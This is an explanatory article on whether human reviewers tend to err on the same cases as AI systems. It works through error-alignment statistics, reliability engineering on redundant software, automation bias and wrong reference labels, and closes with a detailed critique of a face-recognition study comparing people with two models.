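# Do People Make More Mistakes Where an AI System Is Also Wrong?

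## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Organisations that use AI systems to make or suggest decisions often have a person check the result before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks again at a mammogram that software has flagged, or a police officer decides whether two photographs that a face recognition system has paired show the same man. How useful this check is depends on whether people make mistakes on the same cases as the AI system.

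The police officer's system compares a photograph of a suspect with a database and returns a match. If the match is right, the officer's check adds little except delay and a small chance of rejecting it by mistake. If the match is wrong, the officer may be the last person able to stop an arrest. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) cites the case of Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, whom police arrested in January 2020 because of a false match, the first documented case of its kind in the United States. The relevant measure is therefore the officer's accuracy on the pairs of photographs that the system got wrong, rather than on all pairs. Those pairs may well be unusual, such as photographs of two strangers who look so alike that the officer might also mistake them for the same person.

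Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues describe two extremes. In the ideal case, which they call perfect complementarity, people easily handle every case the machine gets wrong. In the worst case, total overlap, people get all of those cases wrong too. They ask whether people are more likely to make a mistake on a task where a system is also wrong, and whether they are more likely still when more than one system is wrong. Both questions apply well beyond faces, and answering them requires some counting.

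### Counting errors on 1,000 items

An *item* is a single case that someone has to judge, such as a pair of faces, a mammogram or a quiz question. The *reference answer* is the one researchers treat as correct when they count errors. In an invented example, a person and a model (the AI system) each judge the same 1,000 items without seeing the other's answers. Each gets 140 wrong. Both are wrong on 52 items, and each of those is a *joint error*. One would get these figures if a minority of items were hard for both the person and the model.

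| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong | 52 | 88 | 140 |
| Person right | 88 | 772 | 860 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The left-hand column holds the 140 items that the model got wrong, where a check could help. The person also got 52 of these wrong, or 37%. Of the 860 items that the model got right, the person got 88 wrong, or 10%. These two percentages are the *conditional human error rates*, and the difference between them, 27 percentage points, is the *error gap*. If the gap were zero, the person's error rate would be the same whether the model was right or wrong.

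If we knew only that this person is right 86% of the time, we would expect her to catch about 120 of the model's 140 errors. She catches 88. That is most of them, so her check has some value, but it is much weaker than her overall accuracy suggests.

If human and model errors were independent, the chance that both are wrong on an item would be 0.14 × 0.14, or 0.0196, which is about 20 items in 1,000. The table has 52. *Error alignment* means that human and model errors fall on the same items more often than their separate error rates predict. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measures it by subtracting the predicted share of joint errors from the observed share, which here gives 0.032, or about 32 surplus joint errors per 1,000 items. The paper also explains that overall accuracy can't show whether errors are aligned, because two equally accurate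 judges might fail on almost exactly the same items. With error rates of 14% each, 1,000 items could contain anywhere from 0 to 140 joint errors.

(The idea is older than the present interest in human review. Kuncheva and Whitaker, in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, were concerned with teams of classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and the joint error appears among their measures as the "double fault".)

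A surplus of 32 items is hard to compare across studies, because its possible size depends on how many errors there were to begin with. The *phi correlation* puts it on a common scale. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes/no variables, here "the person erred" and "the model erred". It is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the two err on exactly the same items. To compute it, multiply the two cells in which person and model fare alike, subtract the product of the two cells in which they fare differently, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

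φ = (52 × 772 − 88 × 88) / √(140 × 860 × 140 × 860) = 32,400 / 120,400 ≈ 0.27

The error gap was also 0.27. The gap and phi are equal whenever the person and the model have the same overall error rate, but otherwise they differ, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a better model makes only 20 errors in 1,000, while the person still makes 140 and is wrong on all 20 of the cases the model gets wrong. Her error rate is then 100% where the model is wrong and 12% where it is right, so she is useless as a check on this model. Yet phi is only about 0.35, which would suggest a moderate association, because she makes 120 errors that the model doesn't, and this lowers phi. The conditional rates describe the reviewer's situation more directly, and phi is mainly useful for comparing one pair of judges with another.

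The conditional rates also have a weakness, because the more important one is calculated only from items the model got wrong. The table has 140 such items, which gives the 37% a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the study had used 100 items, with 14 model errors, the margin would be roughly 25 points. The problem gets worse as models improve, since a model that is right 99% of the time makes only ten errors in a thousand items.

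"The person" is also a simplification. Most studies collect several people's answers to each item, and researchers have to choose how to combine them into one human result. Shi and colleagues take a vote among the raters and score the winning answer. Researchers can also score each person separately and average the scores. Voting tends to remove individual lapses of attention and keep the mistakes that many people make, so the two methods can give different error gaps from the same answers. The average is closer to the case of an officer checking a match alone.

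### High agreement is weak evidence

How often the reviewer and the model agree is a poor measure of whether they make mistakes on the same items. In the table, they are both right or both wrong on 824 items out of 1,000, compared with about 759 for independent judges with the same error rates. Joint errors are more than two and a half times the expected number, yet agreement rises only from 76% to 82%, which hardly anybody would notice.

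Two accurate judges agree most of the time because both are usually right. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the agreement expected from chance alone as the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) calculates that two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time would agree 90.5% of the time, and concludes that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

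Their example becomes more worrying if agreement rises while the accuracies stay fixed. Each judge makes 50 errors over 1,000 items. At 90.5% agreement, they share two or three of those errors, and the person catches about 95% of the model's mistakes. At 95% agreement, they share 25, and the person catches half. At 100%, the person catches none. An organisation may present 95% agreement between its reviewers and its model as a sign of quality, but if both are this accurate, the reviewers are missing half of the model's errors.

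Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people and models can look closely aligned on clear, easy images just because both make few errors there. Researchers who compare image recognition in people and machines therefore tend to use *error consistency*, a score that corrects agreement for what chance would produce.

### Same item, same answer, same cause

Discussions of shared mistakes often treat three questions as one. The first, which the table addresses, is whether people and models fail on the same items. The second is whether they also give the same wrong answer. The third is whether people fail because they have seen the model's answer.

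Two systems can fail on the same item without giving the same wrong answer. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two systems that are about equally accurate, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other bears for books. If they misclassify the same bears, they look alike in a count of joint errors, though few people would think they had gone wrong in the same way. The paper also compares them to students taking a multiple-choice exam. Two students may both miss question 12 only because it is hard. If they keep picking the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be easy to misread.

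A *same-answer error* is a joint error in which the person and the model give the same wrong answer. Some of these matches are also due to chance. If a question has four options and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, about a third of joint errors would match by chance, or 17 of the 52 in the table. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues propose a measure called misclassification agreement, which uses only the joint errors and corrects for chance matches.

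The distinction matters in practice because when a reviewer and the model give different wrong answers, their disagreement is visible and someone may look at the item again. If they give the same wrong answer, nothing distinguishes the item from the hundreds that both got right. In a yes/no task such as face matching, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong answer, so every joint error is a same-answer error.

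Terms vary in the literature. Xu, Dickens and colleagues use "error alignment" for both overlap in the items missed and overlap in the wrong labels given. Using the term only for overlap in the items missed keeps the two questions separate.

### Judging with and without the machine's answer in view

The remaining terms concern cause. A person's judgement is *unaided* if they make it without seeing the model's output and *aided* if they see the output first. *Influence* is the change in their judgement caused by seeing the output. Influence can help, but when it leads to errors it is usually called *automation bias*, an over-reliance on automated advice.

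If the judgements in the table are unaided, the person never saw the model's answers, so following the model can't explain the 32 surplus joint errors. The natural explanation is *shared difficulty*, which means that some items have a property, such as blur in a photograph or ambiguity in a question, that makes both people and models more likely to get them wrong.

That inference fails if the judgements are aided, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that no item is harder than any other, and that the person adopts the model's answer on 27% of items, chosen at random, and judges the rest independently with her usual 14% error rate. On the copied items she is wrong whenever the model is, which gives about 38 joint errors. Chance adds about 14 on the others. The total is 52, and every other cell of the table also matches, so influence alone produces the same counts as shared difficulty alone.

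The copying rate equals phi because of a general result proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025). When one judge copies another with some probability and otherwise answers independently at the same accuracy, the chance-corrected agreement score equals the copying probability. With equal error rates, that score is the same number as phi. Copying is a way of interpreting the score, and the interpretation applies equally to two judges who have never had any contact, so the score can't be used to tell whether copying took place.

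So researchers have to measure shared difficulty from unaided judgements. To measure influence, they need both aided and unaided judgements on the same items, either from separate groups of people or from one group who answer, see the model's output, and answer again. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose that seeing the model's answers cuts a person's errors from 88 to 43 on the items the model got right, and raises them from 52 to 97 on the items it got wrong. Her total stays at 140 errors, but she now catches only 43 of the model's mistakes instead of 88. For this reason, Shi and colleagues report human accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong. They also hold the model fixed when they compare conditions, because otherwise the set of items the model got wrong would change between conditions.

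Wrong reference answers can inflate the number of joint errors even when people judge unaided, because an item that person and model both answer correctly is then counted as a joint error. In a yes/no task with independent errors, one wrong reference answer in every hundred would raise the joint errors in 1,000 items from about 20 to about 27, without any shared difficulty. That is well short of 52, but in a study with a smaller surplus of joint errors, wrong reference answers might account for most of it.

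### Where evidence can come from

The clearest evidence on shared difficulty comes from studies in which people and models judge the same items separately. Researchers have done this with pairs of faces, distorted photographs, factual questions, reasoning problems and questions about whether an AI system is behaving safely. When a task has more than two possible answers, the same data can also show whether people and models give the same wrong answers.

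Experiments that show people the model's answer test whether it influences their judgments. The better ones include a group that doesn't see the answer. Without that group, a high error rate on the items the model got wrong might only mean that those items were hard.

The final kind of evidence is records from systems in use, notably breast screening programmes and police face searches. These involve trained staff and real consequences, which laboratory tasks mostly lack. They are also the hardest to interpret, because the person has often seen the machine's output before deciding, and the correct answer may be known only years later or only for cases that somebody followed up. If the software returned a wrong match and the officer accepted it, the police file records it as correct until someone discovers the error.

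## Why errors can coincide: the probability theory

Two judges who never communicate can still fail on the same items much more often than you would expect from their error rates, if some items are harder than average for both. Reliability engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s to find out how much safety a backup pump or a second computer program would add. The same mathematics applies almost unchanged to a person who checks a model.

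### The covariance formula

Every item x has its own chance of human error, h(x), and its own chance of model error, m(x). We can read h(x) as the share of possible reviewers who would get that item wrong. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, m(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise, and the argument still holds.

If the person judges unaided, the model's answer can't affect hers. On any one item the two errors are then independent, and the chance of both is h(x) × m(x). Statisticians call this conditional independence, because it holds only once the item is fixed. The joint error rate for a whole collection is the average of h(x) × m(x) over its items. An average of products equals the product of the averages plus a term called the covariance, so

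P(both err) = P(person errs) × P(model errs) + Cov(h, m)

The covariance is the average, over all items, of the product of two differences, h(x) minus its average and m(x) minus its average. It is positive if items that are hard for people tend to be hard for the model too, and negative if the model tends to do well where people do badly. If it is zero, the errors are independent over the whole collection.

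In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) give this formula for a radiologist and a program that both look for signs of cancer on a mammogram. They did not expect the covariance to be zero. They point out that a program could be very useful if it were especially good at finding the cancers radiologists find hardest, even if it did much worse on most of the others.

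The covariance is the surplus of joint errors from the invented table of 1,000 items, where it was 0.0324. It also determines the error gap. Where the model is wrong, the human error rate is the overall rate plus the covariance divided by P(model errs), or 0.14 + 0.0324/0.14 = 37%. Where the model is right, it is the overall rate minus the covariance divided by P(model right), or 0.14 − 0.0324/0.86 = 10%. Subtracting one from the other gives

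error gap = Cov(h, m) / [P(model errs) × P(model right)]

### Programs written separately

Strigini and colleagues adapted their approach from research on software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The case for this method depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently. If so, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

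In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million randomly generated cases and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

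The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases more than one version failed, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two occasions eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

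Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. For example, the program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the task they had found hardest.

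The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Using several versions still improved reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three versions from the experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. A human check can likewise be worth having when the person's errors tend to coincide with the AI system's, though it will catch fewer errors than if the two were independent.

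Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proposed an explanation before the experiment appeared, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine a large population of programmers and define the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programs drawn at random from this population have the same probability of failing on any given input, so h and m are the same function, and their covariance is the variance of the difficulty. The chance that both fail is therefore the square of the average difficulty plus this variance. Since a variance can't be negative, both programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

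Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and somebody picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the results were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, which is the average of 16% under the first condition and 36% under the second. The extra percentage point comes entirely from the changing condition, since neither coin affects the other.

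The error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether errors are independent. If people and models failed on half of all items but every item were equally hard, their errors would coincide only by chance. Errors that are rare but concentrated on a few difficult items can coincide much more often than chance predicts. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails too rises from 0.58% to 64%. A very accurate model and a very accurate reviewer could also fail together much more often than independence predicts if their few errors fall on the same strange cases.

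Equal difficulty seems unlikely in any real task. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, trained a program to predict when a person's rating of a search result would violate the rating guidelines, as judged by experts. Given one mistaken and one correct rating from music searches, the program scored the mistaken one as more likely to be wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used both the rater's past record and features of the search.

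A person and a model are less alike than two programmers from the same population, so the variance formula is too strict for them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) generalizes the formula to programs produced by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the variance becomes a covariance. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues explain informally that what one person finds difficult another may find easy. They mention that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulties in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from another experiment, although they call the negative case rather contrived.

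### One model wrong, then two

The formula is easier to understand as reasoning about evidence. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that kind, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the same way, a model's error on an item is evidence that the item is hard. Littlewood credits Hughes, who published a model of hardware failures in 1987, with reaching much the same result as Eckhardt and Lee, apparently independently.

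The table of 1,000 items assumes that 80% of items are easy and 20% are hard. Every judge errs on 5% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, so each judge's overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. On any one item, the judges err independently of each other.

Now suppose a model has got an item wrong. Out of 1,000 items, we would expect it to fail on 40 of the 800 easy ones and 100 of the 200 hard ones, so the chance that this item is hard rises from 20% to 100/140, or 71%. A person has a 50% chance of error on a hard item and a 5% chance on an easy one. Weighted by the chances that this item is hard or easy, the person's chance of error is 37%.

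If a second model is also wrong, the item is almost certainly hard. Both models fail on 2 of the easy items and 50 of the hard ones, so the chance that the item is hard is 50/52, or 96%, and the human error rate on items both models get wrong is 48%.

| Evidence about the item | Chance that it is hard | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14% |
| One model is wrong | 71% | 37% |
| Two models are wrong | 96% | 48% |
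| Three models are wrong | 99.6% | 49.8% |

An error by the second model raises the human error rate by 11 points, and an error by the third raises it by less than 2. The rate can't pass 50%, because more model errors only make it more certain that an item is hard, and people get half of the hard items wrong. If people got 90% of them wrong, the rate would climb towards 90%. The ceiling is the human error rate on the items that are hardest for models, so a study that finds a small increase from the second model to the third may be close to that ceiling.

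The example also assumes that the two models err independently on any one item. If the second were a copy of the first, its error would add no information and the human error rate would stay at 37%. Real pairs of models fall between these two cases, depending on how correlated their errors are.

In this example, the human error rate is 8% when both models are right and 31% when only one is. Disagreement between the models would therefore be a useful warning that people are much more likely than usual to be wrong. But people err most often when both models are wrong, and on yes/no items two wrong models always give the same answer, so disagreement would miss these cases.

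Adding more people would help little. If five people judge each item separately and the majority decides, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time on easy items but still half the time on hard ones. Voting therefore cuts the human error rate from 10% to 6% where the model is right, but only from 37% to 36% where the model is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee show that when more than half of the population fails on an item, a larger panel is more likely than a smaller one to reach the wrong majority.

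### When people and the model find different items hard

Probability theory does not require people to do worse where a model is wrong. For example, suppose the human error rates stay the same but the model's hard items change. The model now errs half the time on a different 20% of items, all easy for people, and 5% of the time on the rest. People and the model each still err on 14% of items overall.

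The person and the model now share about 11 or 12 errors in 1,000, fewer than the 20 expected if their errors were independent. The human error rate is 8% where the model is wrong and 15% where it is right, so the error gap is negative. A reviewer would catch 92% of this model's mistakes, compared with 63% in the original example, although neither the reviewer nor the model is more accurate than before.

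Between these two cases, everything depends on the overlap between the two sets of hard items. If s is the share of all items that are hard for both, then in this example

Cov(h, m) = 0.45² × (s − 0.04)

The 0.45 is the difference between the error rates on hard and easy items, and 0.04 is the overlap expected by chance, since 20% of 20% is 4%. When the sets are identical, s is 0.20 and the covariance is 0.0324, as before. When half of the model's hard items are also hard for people, s is 0.10 and the human error rate on the model's errors is 23%. The gap is positive whenever the sets overlap by more than chance.

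People and models may make some of the same errors, because a blurred photograph contains less information for anyone and a model trained on human labels may learn human mistakes. They may also err on different cases, because software doesn't get tired and people have knowledge of the world that helps them with unusual cases. Which effect is stronger will vary by task. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between two programs rather than assume it, and the same applies to a person and a model.

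### Separating shared difficulty from influence

The covariance formula applies to unaided judgements. If a person sees the model's answer first, she has two error rates for each item, one for when the model is wrong and another for when it is right. Strigini and colleagues write the difference between these rates as t(x). They warn against taking a large t(x) to mean that the model strongly influences people.

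Their numerical example shows the danger, using invented figures for a trial in which every patient has cancer, 80% of the cases are easy and 20% are difficult. The software errs if it fails to mark the cancer, and the radiologist errs if she sends the patient home.

| | Share of cases | Software errs | Radiologist errs when software is wrong | Radiologist errs when software is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
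| Easy cases | 80% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult cases | 20% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Across all cases, radiologists err 61% of the time when the software is wrong and 18% when it is right, a gap of 43 points. Difficult cases make up 59% of the software's errors but only 14% of its successes, and this imbalance accounts for about 12 of the 43 points. The other 31 come from differences within each class of case and look more like the software's influence on the radiologists.

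Even those 31 points might not reflect the software's influence on the radiologist. As Strigini and colleagues explain, a class of "difficult" cases may contain some that are easier for both radiologist and software and others that are harder for both, and within each of these groups the software might not affect the radiologist at all. Dividing cases more finely helps, but nobody can be sure of having found every feature that makes a case hard.

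Strigini and colleagues calculate how the radiologists' error rate in the trial would change if designers made the software ten times less likely to err. Doing this for easy cases would reduce the rate from 23.5% to 23.3%, while doing it for difficult cases would reduce it to 19.8%. The larger improvement depends on radiologists responding to the better output. If the 50-point difference on difficult cases were instead due to hidden variation in difficulty, improving the software would not reduce the radiologists' errors on those cases.

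Unaided judgements of the same items solve much of this problem. The unaided error gap measures shared difficulty, and any additional gap in aided judgement measures influence:

aided gap − unaided gap = (increase in human error where the model is wrong) + (decrease in human error where the model is right)

This follows from writing out the two gaps and rearranging the terms. The person in the invented table made 140 errors with or without the model's answers in view, but her error gap more than doubled:

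| | Human error where model is wrong | Human error where model is right | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 37% | 10% | 27 points |
| Aided | 69% | 5% | 64 points |

So 27 points of the aided gap reflect shared difficulty and 37 reflect influence. Of those 37 points, 32 come from wrong answers that misled her and 5 from correct answers that helped her. A study should report the effects of wrong and correct answers separately, because a model that helped people a great deal and rarely misled them could also produce a large extra gap.

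The subtraction is valid only if the people in the two conditions are comparable. Suppose the aided judgements come from a less skilled group, who err on 70% of hard items instead of 50%. Even if they ignored the model, their error gap would be 39 points, and the comparison would wrongly attribute 12 of these to the model's influence. Assigning people to the two conditions at random avoids this problem. Testing the same people before and after they see the output also avoids it, but some would change their answers on a second look anyway. Such a study therefore ideally needs a group who look twice without seeing the model's answer.

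The items must be comparable too. In the mammogram example, Strigini and colleagues suppose that difficult cases make up 20% of the trial but only 10% of cancers in ordinary practice. With the same radiologists and software, this change alone would reduce the pooled gap from 43 points to 31. Researchers therefore can't subtract an unaided gap measured on one set of items from an aided gap measured on another.

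The subtraction misses any influence that is equally strong whether the model's answer is right or wrong. For example, the model's presence might distract people or make them more careful, which would move both error rates by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. Strigini and colleagues mention that radiologists who had learned to disregard their software might still perform worse because it distracted them. The overall human error rate would show this effect, so it is worth reporting alongside the gap.

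### Wrong reference answers

Wrong reference answers add false joint errors even when people judge unaided, and they can create an error gap where none exists. Suppose a person and a model each err on 5% of a set of yes/no items, independently and with no hard items. The true human error rate is 5% whether the model is right or wrong. Now suppose 2% of the reference answers are also wrong, independently of both judges' mistakes.

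Of 1,000 items, 980 have correct reference answers, and the model makes 49 genuine errors on them. The other 20 have wrong reference answers, so correct answers to them are marked wrong. This happens to the model about 19 times, bringing its apparent errors to 68. The person is also marked wrong on between 2 and 3 of the 49 genuine errors and on about 18 of the 19 false ones. Her apparent error rate is therefore 30% where the model is marked wrong and 5% where it is marked right, a 25-point gap caused entirely by the 20 wrong reference answers.

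In the covariance formula, an item with a wrong reference answer behaves like an extremely hard item, on which both judges "err" 95% of the time. If two such models are both marked wrong, the person's apparent error rate is 84%, and with more models it would approach 95%. Wrong reference answers can therefore mimic both the gap itself and the further rise in human error when a second model is also wrong. If people appear to err nearly 100% of the time on items that several models miss, that is a reason to suspect the reference answers, although some items do fool almost everybody.

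This problem is worse for more accurate models. If the model's true error rate falls to 1% and everything else stays the same, it makes about 10 real errors in 1,000 items, and about 20 of its correct answers are still marked wrong. The person would catch 95% of the model's real errors, but her apparent error rate on the items marked wrong would rise to 65%, making her look nearly useless as a reviewer.

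When items have more than two possible answers, wrong reference answers also create false same-answer errors. If the person and the model both give the correct answer but the reference answer is wrong, they appear to have made the same mistake. Correcting for chance agreement does not remove this effect, because their agreement is not due to chance.

How common such items are depends on the collection. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) tested recent language models on two well-known collections of arguments, asking them to decide whether a text supported or opposed a claim. They report that some entries are off-topic, are not arguments, or rephrase the conclusion instead of giving a reason for it. Some of these seem to have no clear right answer, so a sensible person and a sensible model could easily both be marked wrong.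 Peters and colleagues cite research which found that correcting the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would change the ranking of the models tested on it.

Errors in the reference answers can also understate alignment. The people who wrote those answers may have made the same mistakes that reviewers tend to make. If so, a reviewer who repeats the mistake gets marked right, while a model that avoids it gets marked wrong. People then appear to do well on some of the items counted as model errors, which shrinks the gap.

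Rechecking the items marked as model errors can remove most of the false gap. In the example with 5% error rates, an expert who rechecked all 68 of these items would find 19 of the 20 wrong reference answers. On the remaining 49 items, the human error rate would be 5%, as it should be. However, this method finds wrong reference answers only where the model disagrees with them. Peters and colleagues note that when a model and the people who labelled the data misread an item in the same way, their answers agree and the mistake can go undetected. A study that corrects its reference answers this way may therefore remove false joint errors but miss some real ones.

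## Face matching: people compared with two models

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues had unaided people and two face recognition models judge whether the same pairs of photographs showed one person or two. People made more mistakes where the models were wrong, but almost entirely on pairs that showed the same person twice. The participants were nearly always right when the photographs showed two different people, even where a model was wrong.

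### The photographs, the models and the people

The photographs came from DemogPairs, a collection of 10,800 images of 600 people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The two models, IR50+ArcFace (IR50) and LightCNN, each turn a pair of photographs into two lists of numbers and measure the distance between the lists. If the distance is below a threshold, the model classifies the photographs as showing the same person. Both models were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photographs, mostly of White people. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known public test, IR50 is 99.78% accurate and LightCNN is 99.40% accurate.

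The researchers ran both models on 5,460 pairs, and at least one model was wrong on 363 of them. They couldn't have people judge all 5,460, so they used those 363 and a random sample of 180 pairs that both models got right. Half of the sampled pairs showed the same person and half showed different people.

Three people recruited online judged each pair. One identified as Asian, one as Black and one as White. They answered the question "Are they the same person?" on a five-point scale from "No" through "Not sure" to "Yes". Each of the 162 participants in the analysis judged ten pairs. The researchers averaged the three answers for each pair and counted a human error if the average was wrong, so "human error" here means an error by the group of three.

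### The models' errors coincide

A model can make two kinds of mistake on this task. It makes a *false match* when it judges that photographs of two different people show the same person, and a *missed match* when it judges that two photographs of one person show different people.

| | IR50 wrong | LightCNN wrong | Both wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person (missed matches) | 160 | 181 | 104 | 237 |
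| Different people (false matches) | 71 | 88 | 33 | 126 |
| All pairs | 231 | 269 | 137 | 363 |

If the two models erred independently, they would both be wrong on 231 × 269 / 5,460 ≈ 11 pairs. They were both wrong on 137, twelve times as many. LightCNN failed on 59% of the pairs that IR50 got wrong and 2.5% of the pairs that IR50 got right. The phi correlation between their errors is 0.53. The models learned from the same photographs, which may explain some of this overlap and makes their joint failures weaker evidence that a pair is hard.

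Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also report an agreement score that seems to conflict with the large surplus of joint errors. They use Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for anything less. The models score 0.92 over all pairs but −0.29 on the 363 pairs where at least one model was wrong, which the researchers interpret as great disagreement. However, this selection leaves out the 5,097 pairs on which both models were right and so agreed. On the 363 that remain, the models agree 38% of the time, while chance agreement under the kappa formula is 52%. The negative score results from how the pairs were chosen and is compatible with the surplus of joint errors.

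### Pairs showing the same person

The annotators got about 30% of the 327 same-person pairs wrong, or about 98 pairs, and their errors were concentrated on the 237 pairs that a model had also missed. Their error rate on those 237 pairs would be 30% if the errors were spread evenly across all 327, and 41% if all 98 errors were among the 237. So the annotators correctly matched between 59% and 70% of the pairs that a model had missed.

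The annotators' answers on missed matches differed significantly from their answers on same-person pairs that both models got right (p far below 0.0001). People were also more likely to be wrong when both models had failed than when only one had, as one would expect if a second failure indicates a harder pair. Answers on the 104 pairs that both models missed differed significantly from answers on the 56 that only IR50 missed (p < 0.001) and the 77 that only LightCNN missed (p far below 0.0001). For same-person pairs, the answer to both of the paper's questions about shared errors is yes.

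People and models may also fail on these pairs in a similar way. When both were wrong about a same-person pair, the similarity people perceived and the similarity the models computed did not differ significantly (p = 0.35). They did differ significantly in every other combination of right and wrong answers that the researchers tested. This is weak evidence of similarity, because a small or noisy sample can also produce a non-significant difference.

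### Pairs showing different people

The annotators made 6 errors (4.8%) on the 126 pairs that at least one model falsely matched, and none on the 90 sampled pairs of different people that both models got right. They would have caught about 95% of the false matches, the kind of mistake that led to the arrest of Robert Williams.

However, they found the false matches harder. Their answers shifted from "No" on the correctly rejected pairs towards "Probably not" on the false matches, and the difference was again highly significant (p far below 0.0001). For the six errors, the average answers were close to "Not sure".

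Some of the false matches were easy for people to spot because the two faces looked clearly different. The researchers asked annotators who had not answered "Yes" whether the two people seemed alike in gender expression and ethnic appearance. Annotators were more confident that a falsely matched pair showed two different people when they saw a difference in either (p far below 0.0001). A model that compares distances between lists of numbers can match a man with a woman, which a person would rarely do. How well people catch false matches therefore depends on how many are this easy. A search through a large database, for instance, tends to return people who look alike, so fewer of its false matches are easy to spot.

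The evidence that a second model's failure matters is weaker here. Answers to the 33 joint false matches differed significantly from answers to the 38 made only by IR50 (p < 0.001), but not from answers to the 55 made only by LightCNN (p = 0.17). With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. But the significant difference was in how certain people were, and Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that people are about equally likely to err on a false match whether one or both models made it.

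### What the tests can and can't support

All these p-values come from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which look for any difference between two distributions of answers. A shift from "No" to "Probably not" can make such a test highly significant even if nobody gives a wrong answer. This matters most for pairs of different people, where participants made only six errors, all on pairs the models also got wrong. If the errors had fallen at random among the 216 pairs, all six would have landed on the models' errors about 4% of the time, so this is modest evidence of error alignment, much weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The 4.8% error rate is also imprecise, and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 10%.

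The tests also don't account for each participant answering ten questions, so a careless or overconfident participant affects several pairs at once. A regression that predicts each error, with separate terms for the participant and the pair, would handle this better and estimate the error gap directly. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues have published their data and code, so someone could run this regression.

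A bigger problem is that different people judged the models' errors and the models' successes. The researchers showed the 363 errors to 164 participants and later showed the 180 correct pairs to another 69. These 233 people were all the participants left after exclusions, so nobody seems to have judged both kinds of pair. If the first group was less skilled, that alone would produce an error gap. The first group also saw only hard pairs, about two thirds of which showed the same person, and this may have changed how willing they were to say "Yes". These differences could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, given how large it is on same-person pairs. The comparison between one model's errors and two models' errors doesn't have this weakness, because it uses only the first group.

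Sampling the correct pairs does not change the conditional human error rates, since each is calculated within its own set of pairs, but it does affect any overall error rate. Model errors make up two thirds of the pairs that people judged but under 7% of the original 5,460, so the annotators' 30% error rate on same-person pairs is well above what it would have been on the full collection. The sample of correct pairs is also small, so zero errors in 90 pairs of different people is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

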